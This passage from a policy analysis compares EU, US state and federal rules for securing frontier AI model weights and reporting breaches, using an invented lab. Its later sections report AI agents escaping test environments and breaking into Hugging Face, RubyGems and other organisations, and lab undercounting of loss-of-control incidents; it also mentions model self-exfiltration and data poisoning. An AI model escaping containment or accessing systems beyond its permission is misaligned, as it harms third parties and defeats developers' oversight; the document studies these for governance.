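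Rules that set an outcome therefore stay useful longer, but they are harder for inspectors to check than rules that require a specific measure, such as hardware keys for engineers. Nobody can directly observe whether a whole system would defeat ten skilled criminals with €1 million. The Code reduces this problem by combining a required outcome with a list of specific measures.

The regimes differ on physical security. Under the Code, Northlake must let only staff who need access into its data centre and regularly search for unauthorised people or devices. Because it rents the building, it has to obtain the rights to do this from the landlord. The clause on weights in SB 53 refers only to "cybersecurity practices", so Northlake could probably leave guards and locks out of its public framework.

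Experts who spoke to RAND also disagreed about advanced physical measures, such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio emissions. Some of those with a background in conventional cybersecurity said the measures might not be worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The attackers Northlake chooses to defend against should determine whether it needs these measures, since a criminal group is unlikely to use that kind of eavesdropping.

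The duties also change differently at launch. The Code's security duty continues until Northlake publishes or deletes the weights. While the model remains among its most capable, Northlake must also update its Model Report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. Under the state laws, the duty to describe weight security might end at launch, depending on how a court reads "unreleased". The federal review focuses on the weeks before release, so a team that plans only for that review could relax its security after launch, while the Code still calls for full protection.

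### Guarding the weights and losing the methods

Much of what a rival would want from Northlake is outside the weights file. RAND's 2026 study concerns one such target, algorithmic insights, which it defines as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. These include better model designs, ways to clean training data, and tricks that make a finished model more capable or cheaper to run.

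These methods save a great deal of money. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed halves three times in two years, so a rival who was two years behind and stole everything Northlake had learned in that time could train a $400 million model for $50 million. The real saving would be smaller, because the rival would have discovered or read about some of the methods anyway.

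A thief who steals weights gets one working model immediately. Stolen methods are useless without computers and engineers, but a rival that has both can apply them to every model it builds afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Anyone who had stolen that technique before it was published could have made each of their later models much more usable.

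Northlake's defences for its weights barely affect this kind of theft. Under its limit of half a gigabyte a day, sending out the new model's full file would take almost 22 years. A page of notes on a training method takes up about 3 kilobytes, so the same limit would allow more than 160,000 pages a day. The dishonest employee can also explain the idea in person, without using the network.

To the 38 routes in its earlier report on weights, RAND added six that are specific to insights. Five depend on people talking, leaving or failing to notice a watcher:

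- former employees who take knowledge with them
- conversations designed to draw out secrets
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder

In the sixth attack, someone poisons training data so that a model later reveals insights. A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets without an attacker. For instance, a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might show an engineer a secret from another team's project.

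RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only the part of the research they need. At the second of RAND's five levels for insights, this is an informal habit. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments and controls what passes between them. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

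This would disrupt a research lab, where progress often comes from combining ideas from different teams. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong security is necessary and disruptive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption. RAND considers it reasonable for a company to aim for the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its methods. RAND drew on just 20 experts and takes no position on which insights a company should protect, so its study can't settle how far Northlake should go.

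The binding rules barely address the problem. The security measures in the final EU Code protect only parameters, and the Code even requires signatories to document some of their methods for the AI Office. A Model Report outlines the model's training method and, where relevant to systemic risk, may also cover new architectures or new ways of improving capabilities. The company must keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years after the model goes on sale and provide it on request.

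The reports go to the AI Office unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Regulators have good reasons to want this information, and most of the passages require only a summary. Northlake should still treat the report itself as secret, and describe what a technique achieves without explaining how to carry it out.

SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets, according to the text in AGORA, so it does not force them to publish their methods. But its security clause covers only weights. Federal policy is broader in principle, since Executive Order 14409 is meant to protect intellectual property. RAND thinks companies may need government help to reach the highest levels of security. In 2025, xAI promised to protect "critical model information", which could include methods. Most other developers' pledges focus on weights.

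### Copying through the customer service

The rival has to wait until Northlake sells the model or gives partners early access. It can then distil the model by buying answers like any other customer.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by companies based in China. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say the companies spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers that hide users' details and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When a developer blocks one path, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also check the answers for signs that the developer is deliberately making them worse.

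Limits on outgoing data do not help much here. At about four bytes per token, two billion tokens come to 8 gigabytes, which is one five-hundredth the size of Northlake's weights file. Northlake also intends to send this text to customers, so a limit low enough to stop the rival would keep Northlake from serving them.

It is unclear whether the Code's security commitment applies to distillation. The commitment covers "unauthorised access", and an account opened under a false name could count. But the listed measures protect parameters, and none is designed to identify a customer who is copying the model. The Code's separate list of *safety* measures is more useful, with examples such as monitoring questions and answers and restricting access to vetted users. These are meant to prevent misuse, but they would also make distillation harder.

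The state laws do not cover distillation. SB 53 concerns the modification or transfer of a developer's weights, and the rival trains new weights rather than transferring Northlake's. If the rival used model extraction to calculate Northlake's actual weights from the answers, that would arguably be an unauthorised transfer, and the Code's rules on parameters would apply too.

Federal agencies have gone furthest by recommending countermeasures, though commentators doubt how much the government can achieve. The government promised in spring 2026 to fight distillation, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, did not expect its plan to frighten Chinese labs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes one aim of distillation as understanding how a model reasons. Northlake could make that harder by showing customers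 only a summary of the model's reasoning, but this would also make the model's answers harder to check.

Even perfect monitoring of accounts would not stop all distillation. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but rivals can also buy conversations from third parties. Customers may have held those conversations for ordinary reasons, so their accounts would not look suspicious to Northlake.

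### The smallest common programme

Leaving aside incident reports, Northlake could satisfy the security provisions of every published rule with the following programme.

| Element | Rules that call for it |
|---|---|
| A Security Goal that names criminal groups, insiders and any other attackers Northlake expects | EU Code |
| The measures in Appendix 4, or equivalents, wherever Northlake keeps weights | EU Code |
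| Coverage of all weights that are not public, from training until deletion | EU Code; state laws on the broad reading |
| Capability thresholds, with safeguards linked to them | EU Code and state laws |
| A Model Report before launch, with regular updates | EU Code |
| A public framework that explains in detail how Northlake protects weights | State laws; New York for the detail |
| Records showing that Northlake follows its framework, and a yearly outside audit | State laws; Illinois for the audit |

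Nearly all the technical work comes from the Code, while the states add publication and the audit. Northlake must also keep any stricter promises in its public framework. The federal advice adds nothing compulsory. The White House has not published the federal review framework, so nobody outside the process can test the programme against it.

METR's sample framework is a practical starting point because it marks which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. Northlake could write the confidential description for the AI Office first, then make a public version by removing sensitive figures and keeping only the commitments it is sure it can meet. It should not publish the confidential description unchanged, since thieves would read it and California could enforce every promise in it. The two versions must still agree. If Northlake told the public that it defends against foreign governments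 but left them out of its Security Goal, it could face a claim that the public statement was misleading.

This programme would probably stop the criminals with the stolen password, but the other attackers would have a better chance. The employee could copy weights slowly enough to stay within the data limit, or take a training method to a new job. Malicious code could arrive in a routine update. The intelligence service could spend ten times the budget of the Code's minimum attacker on a standard operation. The rival could buy other people's conversations.

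At little cost, Northlake could also require two people to approve any copy of the weights, test non-urgent updates on an isolated machine before installing them, share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and look for patterns of copying across accounts and resellers. These steps would make theft by the employee, the supplier or the rival less likely.

They would do much less against the intelligence service. Northlake would need isolated facilities and much stricter staff vetting, and RAND warns that the most demanding versions of these can take years to set up. Northlake launches in three months, so it can't have them in place for this model. It could delay the launch, accept the risk and explain it to the AI Office, or start work now on protecting the next model.

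## Reporting to authorities, handling a breach and facing enforcement

Northlake has to explain its security measures to regulators whatever it decides about the intelligence service, and it may have to tell them if those measures fail. European officials would read far more about the measures than American officials would, and Northlake would have to report some thefts to them that it would not have to report to California.

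### Who sees the evidence

Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's Code, a Model Report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure in place, and how those measures meet the goal. It must also describe how they compare with guidance such as RAND's. A signatory can therefore cite RAND's SL3 to support its case, but it doesn't have to reach that level. The signatory must also outline any new protections it plans for future versions of the model.

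Measure 7.4 adds any available reports from outside security reviewers, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If Northlake's contract with its testers forbids sharing their findings, the AI Office may never read the report that lists the weaknesses. Northlake should negotiate permission to share it before the tests begin.

Measure 7.7 requires signatories to submit the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report. The interim report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, but it can leave out the description of security required by Measure 7.3. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives a description of how its developer protects the weights.

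The European public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may also remove anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California relies mainly on public documents with permitted redactions. Its Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report on incidents with the developers' names removed. Few companies are large enough to be covered, so readers may still guess which one had the incident.

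### What an American secrecy rule could hide from Brussels

Measure 7.7 allows redactions in a Model Report only if national security laws that bind the signatory require them, so a signatory cannot redact information just to protect trade secrets. American classification rules normally cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so Northlake could not usually cite them to withhold its own description of how it encrypts the weights.

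The position changes once government information becomes part of Northlake's security planning. Suppose the NSA tests Northlake's data centre at the company's request, finds a weakness that a foreign intelligence service could use to get in, and classifies the finding. Once Northlake has fixed the weakness, it can probably describe the new protection to the AI Office without explaining what prompted it, but until then the redaction would hide a fact that the AI Office needs to judge whether the protection is adequate. The classified tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409 create a similar problem, because the results could show how valuable a model would be to a hostile state.

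Northlake might have to withhold more from officials in Brussels if the Commerce Department issued an export order like its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but covering technical details of a model's security. The Code does not define "national security laws", so the AI Office and Northlake might disagree about whether export law counts as one.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe and justify its redactions, but Measure 7.7 does not. Northlake should do so anyway, because it has to show that its protection is adequate and can't do that with redacted text alone.

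The rule for incident reports is stricter. Measure 9.2 permits redactions needed to comply with other EU law, but not with American law. If thieves exploited the weakness that the NSA had classified, Northlake could have to report facts to the AI Office that American law forbids it to disclose. Northlake should therefore ask the NSA, before accepting the test, which facts it could share after a breach.

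### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose Northlake discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that criminals have copied the complete weights of its main model. Its service still works, no customer data is missing and nobody is hurt.

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, Northlake has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The glossary extends this phrase to access or transfer by any "unauthorised actor", so it covers human thieves as well as a model that copies itself. The five days start when Northlake becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonably likely suspicion is enough to require a report. Northlake should count weekends, because this deadline, unlike others in the Code, is not in business days.

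| Date in 2027 | Event | Duty under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Northlake discovers the theft | The five days begin |
| 6 March | Investigation continues | Initial report due |
| 3 April | Incident still unresolved | Update due, four weeks after the initial report |
| 30 April | Northlake completes its corrective measures | The 60 days begin |
| 29 June | | Final report due |

The initial report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. Northlake must also describe its response and recommend any action that authorities should take. It can leave the root cause analysis until later, and it states in the report what it doesn't yet know.

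Northlake can resolve the incident even if it cannot recover the stolen copy. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. For a stolen model, that would include working out what the thieves could do with it. Northlake must also update its Model Report if the theft undermines its argument that the model's risks are acceptable.

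Five days is very little time to reconstruct an intrusion that may have lasted for months. The Code's recitals warn that relevant information is often scattered and may be overwritten before a company notices an incident. Northlake should therefore decide in advance how long to keep access logs, who can declare a suspected theft and who signs the report. On 1 March, it should preserve the logs before its engineers start rebuilding servers. The recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so Northlake's lawyers have less reason to delay.

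In California, Northlake has nothing to report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and this theft does not fit any of them:

- **Access to, modification of or theft of weights** counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from an incident in which the model itself does something such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. Here people copied a file.
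- **Loss of control of a model** must also cause death or injury.
- **Deception by a model** must be directed at its developer's controls or monitoring.

The California State Assembly's analysis describes the condition on weight theft in the same words. The condition was added late, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to new amendments. A developer could therefore lose its most valuable model to a criminal group without having to tell the state, provided the theft caused no death or bodily injury.

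An employee might tell the state instead. The whistleblower part of SB 53 uses a broader definition that also covers a theft of weights causing damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not add to what the company must report. A protected employee could go to the Attorney General if they had reasonable cause to believe that Northlake had broken its published framework, for instance by letting one person export weights alone.

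New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislators passed in 2025 would probably have covered this theft, because it counted a theft of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If New York's amended Act and the Illinois Act follow California's injury condition, Northlake does not have to report the theft in either state. However, an outside auditor could still learn of it through the Illinois audit that begins in 2028, because checking whether Northlake followed its framework may involve asking for the records of any breach.

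### If the stolen model leads to a death

Suppose the thieves use the copy to attack a hospital's computers in April and a patient dies as a result. Northlake learns of the connection on 20 April.

The theft has now resulted in a death, so it is now a critical safety incident in California. Northlake must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, which means by 5 May. If the incident poses an imminent risk of further deaths or serious injuries, Northlake must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the 72-hour deadline would fall on 23 April if Northlake established the connection to the theft on the day it learned of the death.

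The 24-hour rule has a gap because it applies only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent danger, and the theft did not become such an incident until somebody was hurt. If Northlake had learned on 10 April that the thieves were about to attack the hospital, SB 53, read literally, would not have required a warning. Northlake should still have called the police and the hospital.

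The Code's deadline depends on the harm. Northlake would have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cyberattack and ten to report a death. It should work to the shortest deadline that might apply, because it may not know for weeks whether the hospital's systems can recover. The Code allows a signatory to cover similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, but a death seven weeks after the theft is better reported separately.

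### Whether a breach without physical harm is "serious"

The five-day deadline for reporting a theft that causes no harm is less certain than the Code suggests. The duty to report comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to "serious incidents". The Act defines these by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, and does not list stolen weights. The Code's glossary also gives the Act's definitions priority over its own.

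Northlake should report within five days, although the Code could be read strictly to require no report until the theft causes one of those harms. Under that reading, the separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches would serve little purpose, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in a way that helps reduce systemic risk. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have a better argument for waiting.

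OpenAI faced this uncertainty after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In a consultancy's blog post, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) suggested that the company had reported more than the Act required. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considered the incident reportable but warned that future ones might not be.

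OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped testing and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to the news outlet Euractiv and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents the omission as a failure to follow the Act, but notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The omission therefore does not clearly prove a violation.

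Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In practice, companies still decide how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). The AI Office could at least remove the doubt about theft by briefly stating that copying a systemic-risk model's weights is always a serious incident.

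### What the AI Office can do and has done

The Commission could not enforce providers' duties under the AI Act during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use four main powers, which 高 lists by article:

| Article | Power | Possible use after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for access logs and security reviews |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | Test what the thieves could do with it |
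| 93 | Require corrective measures | Order stronger protection for the remaining copies |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise inadequate protection |

The office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. None of these measures would retrieve a stolen file, and withdrawing the original would hurt Northlake's customers. Orders to improve security are more useful after a theft, especially if the weakness that allowed it also exposes the next model.

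Outsiders can report problems to the office through a complaint tool, a secure channel for whistleblowers or a route for companies that build products on other providers' models. Northlake's business customers could use that last route to complain about its cybersecurity. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Its staff is small for this work. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code had supported a staff of 100 for the office's AI safety unit. A team of 36 can read Model Reports and question a few companies closely, but would struggle to inspect every major developer's data centres.

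The office began with the information requests of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that these went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

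OpenAI and Anthropic then received requests about specific incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet fined either company over the incidents.

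A legal dispute could limit these cases. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired.

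Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. Gori told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. On that view, the AI Office's powers over a model still in testing are uncertain.

The answer also affects weight security. If thieves copied Northlake's new model three months before launch, Northlake could argue that the Act did not yet protect it. The Commission's reading makes more sense for theft, because a thief can use a finished model before its developer starts selling it. Northlake's commitments under the Code would apply either way, but a court would have to decide whether the Act itself applied before launch.

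Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that the power to restrict a model is limited in practice, because the provider can say that it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Pandit suggested checking whether signatories keep the Code's commitments, including those to reassess risks after serious incidents. After a weight theft, that would mean checking how well every current model is protected, not just the stolen one.

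The Commission has continued to refer publicly to its strongest powers. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalling models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better guide to how readily the Commission uses these powers.

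### What a violation can cost

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $900 million. California's SB 53 sets penalties according to severity, up to $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove 900 violations, each penalized at the maximum, to reach the same total.

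| | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| With $30 billion in revenue | $900 million | $1 million per violation |
| Time needed to earn that amount | About 11 days | About 18 minutes |

SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. If engineers at the company broke a published two-person rule 40 times, the Attorney General might claim 40 violations and up to $40 million. The company would reply that it had broken one promise, which is one violation. Even $40 million is about 0.13% of the company's revenue, and probably less than the cost of guarding the weights well.

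New York's penalties are somewhat higher. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU fine could be harsher for small companies. Varenne, the invented European lab, earns $90 million a year, so 3% would be only $2.7 million. The €15 million figure applies instead, which is more than a sixth of Varenne's revenue. By contrast, SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one would face no penalty under that law for failing to report a critical safety incident.

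These are maximums, and the Commission would have to justify any fine as proportionate to the violation. But a large company cannot treat a possible $900 million fine as an ordinary business expense, as it could a $1 million penalty. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, so a company that understates a breach in its answer risks a second violation.

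### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the intrusion reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

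The state relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations and change its practices under court order.

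Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) also reports that the state blames a lack of safeguards.

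OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had announced some of those safeguards in August.

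Other labs have had similar incidents. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test, Soares reports. This supports OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out, but it does not rebut the charge of misleading the public. It could also help the state, since a risk that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 may matter more in court. OpenAI might explain it by showing that the missing incidents were minor or that the two counts used different definitions. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

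Bonta's choice of laws reflects the limits of SB 53. Nobody was physically hurt, so the break-in would not count as a critical safety incident through loss of control, and SB 53's penalty section allows monetary penalties but not orders to improve security. The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, and California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. Penalties for 360,000 violations would total $900 million, equal to the EU maximum for a developer with $30 billion in revenue.

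The same laws could apply to Northlake after the theft of 1 March. SB 53 would not require it to report the theft, but the Attorney General could sue if Northlake had misled customers about how well it guarded the weights. Investigators could subpoena the company's copy of its report to the AI Office, as they subpoenaed OpenAI in September. If that report describes the theft while Northlake's website still claims that nobody has ever stolen one of its models, the state would have much of the evidence it needs.

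## Judging which regime will set the working benchmark

Northlake, the invented American lab, can satisfy several governments with one programme, but its engineers still need a single standard, the working benchmark, to design and test against. This benchmark does not have to be a law. For example, American shops that take card payments follow a security standard that the card companies wrote and enforce through contracts.

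A standard can do this job for model weights if it passes five tests:

- An engineer can tell from it what to build and which attackers to stop.
- Outsiders can check whether a company meets it.
- A company that misses it loses money, customers or permission to sell.
- Somebody updates it as models and attacks change.
- Several jurisdictions accept it, so a company does not have to build twice.

As of December 2026, no candidate passes all five tests. One candidate, a European harmonised standard, does not exist yet. European standards bodies would write this technical standard at the Commission's request.

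| Candidate | Specific | Checkable by outsiders | Consequences | Kept current | Accepted widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Mostly, but providers judge which attackers to expect | By the AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | Chairs recommended regular reviews | EU, with many American signatories |
| European harmonised standard | Could be | Could be | Same fines, with legal protection for companies that comply | Slowly | EU at first |
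| State disclosure law | No | Public text; Illinois audit from 2028 | Penalties for broken promises | Companies review their frameworks yearly | Three states |
| Federal practice | Partly | Hardly, where terms are secret | Lost contracts | At the agencies' discretion | United States |
| Developers' own tiers | Varies | Hardly | Mostly through state law | Often | Each company has its own |
| RAND's levels | On attackers, yes; less on the top levels' measures | No official certifier | None | SL5 has its own project | Companies and regulators on both continents refer to them |

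### Lessons from other industries

Other industries faced the same choice earlier. RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes by its own count, although its table lists eight. These protect chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified information held by contractors, other defence information, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. The researchers deliberately chose regimes that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether companies must take part.

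They also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, AI companies and the security field. They started from RAND's own security levels to ask which controls the labs find hardest to put in place.

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs a body with authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or benefits to enforce it. Regimes that were weak in one of these had less compliance and more security gaps. The researchers also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and capacity, and involving the affected companies in the design. These findings support most of the five tests, but they don't cover international acceptance because all the regimes are American.

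The study then sketches four ways to govern AI security and rates each.

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates an institute in the Commerce Department that inspects and penalises developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers meet tiered standards before agencies may use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
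| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and lists certified companies | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their practices; agencies share intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

Only the government-enforced option includes break-in tests by the government and explicit goals for stopping nation-states. The United States today is close to the last row. The EU is closer to the first, but the Code has neither feature.

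The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and they mostly follow from how the schemes are designed, since a compulsory scheme covers more companies than a voluntary one. The study does not show that companies under strict regimes suffered fewer thefts. A compulsory scheme can also end, as the chemical plant programme did in July 2023 when Congress let its legal authority lapse.

### Why the Code reaches beyond Europe

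The best argument for the Code is that a developer cannot secure a model for one market only. Northlake can show European customers a different privacy notice, but a thief who copies the weights from a server in Texas gets the same model that Northlake sells in Berlin. If EU law requires adequate protection for that model, Northlake has to provide it wherever a copy exists. It could avoid this duty only by keeping the model off the EU market, because the possible fines are too large for it to sell there without complying.

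Companies and advisers already treat the Code as their main reference. METR based its sample framework primarily on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and secondarily on developers' policies and SB 53. OpenAI explains in one governance framework how its practices align with both California's law and the Code. A company that writes one document for two governments will usually organise it around the more detailed rules.

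The main objection is that the Code doesn't fix the level of protection, and the confidentiality of Model Reports makes it hard for a common level to emerge. Suppose the AI Office accepts Northlake's limit of half a gigabyte a day on outgoing data but tells another lab that two gigabytes is too much. Neither lab would learn of the other's result, and a third lab would have to guess what limit was acceptable. Court judgments gradually give a vague word like "adequate" a meaning because lawyers can read them, but confidential Model Reports will not do this unless the AI Office publishes guidance or decisions based on them.

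### How a harmonised standard could replace the Code

The Code is a temporary arrangement under the AI Act. Article 55(2) lets providers of systemic-risk models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that complies with such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, so regulators treat it as meeting the duty unless they can show otherwise. Signing the Code earns trust and makes compliance simpler to show, but it does not give the provider this presumption.

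To create the standard, the Commission would send a request to the European standards bodies, whose committees of industry and other experts would draft and vote on a text. The presumption would begin when the Commission published a reference to the text in the EU's Official Journal, and would apply only to the parts of the duty that the standard covers. If the standard covered computer networks but not buildings, Northlake would still have to prove by other means that its data centre was physically secure.

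A good standard would probably be the best benchmark because it would be public, it would specify what engineers should build, and outside auditors could test against it. America's electricity grid has a similar arrangement, in which an industry body drafts security standards and a federal regulator makes them binding. European bodies often adopt international standards, so the same text could later be used in other countries.

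A European standard for frontier models is much less likely to become the benchmark because it would take years to write. In 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the drafters missed the original deadline of April 2025. At that pace, a standard for frontier models requested in early 2027 would arrive in 2029 or later, after Northlake had launched several models. The committees would also have to agree on what it takes to stop a state attacker, and RAND's experts could not agree on that.

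*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October by Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out a plan to develop practices with companies and other governments that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not intend to impose requirements. The resulting practices could save a standards committee time, but they give Northlake nothing to certify against in 2027.

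### What American law and contracts can add

State disclosure law fails the first test because SB 53 and the state laws modeled on it set no level of protection. These laws are most useful for making other standards enforceable. If Northlake writes in its California framework that it aims for SL3 and follows the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code, the Attorney General can pursue it for failing to implement those measures. From 2028 an Illinois auditor would also check whether it follows them. California could therefore enforce a European list of measures that its legislature never voted on, but only against companies that choose to include the list in their published frameworks.

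Federal contracts could set a level of protection as well as a penalty. One regime RAND studied is a defence contract clause that requires suppliers to protect sensitive information. The clause refers to a NIST catalogue of controls, which made this technical guidance a condition of doing business with the Pentagon. Contracts could impose the baseline practices that NSPM-11 calls for on AI developers in the same way. The NSA also knows more than any European regulator about how foreign intelligence services break into companies, so a baseline it helped write might be the most realistic about state attackers.

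This route is limited because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, developers may decline government work if the terms are too strict. Secrecy is a greater obstacle. Northlake's competitors cannot build to a contract they have never seen, and the AI Office cannot compare a Model Report with a classified baseline. NIST could solve this by publishing a set of controls for frontier developers, but it has not yet released a draft. The defence clause shows another weakness. For years suppliers largely assessed themselves, and the Pentagon later added outside assessments because it could not rely on the results.

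### Company tiers and RAND's levels

Developers' own tiers have the advantage of speed, because the people who write them know the systems and can respond to a new attack in weeks. The tiers also cover companies that no other candidate regime covers. METR found that weight security was a common component of twelve published policies, including those of the Korean company Naver and the Emirati company G42.

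But a tier is hard to use outside the company that wrote it. Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes some insiders whom RAND's SL3 includes, and OpenAI's tiers do not specify a class of outside attacker. A developer can also lower its own tier's requirements just before having to meet them, as Anthropic did in May 2025. The policies also lack shared reference points. According to Mitch and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew variously on NIST's catalogue, accounting and ISO standards, RAND's report and the NSA's 2024 advice.

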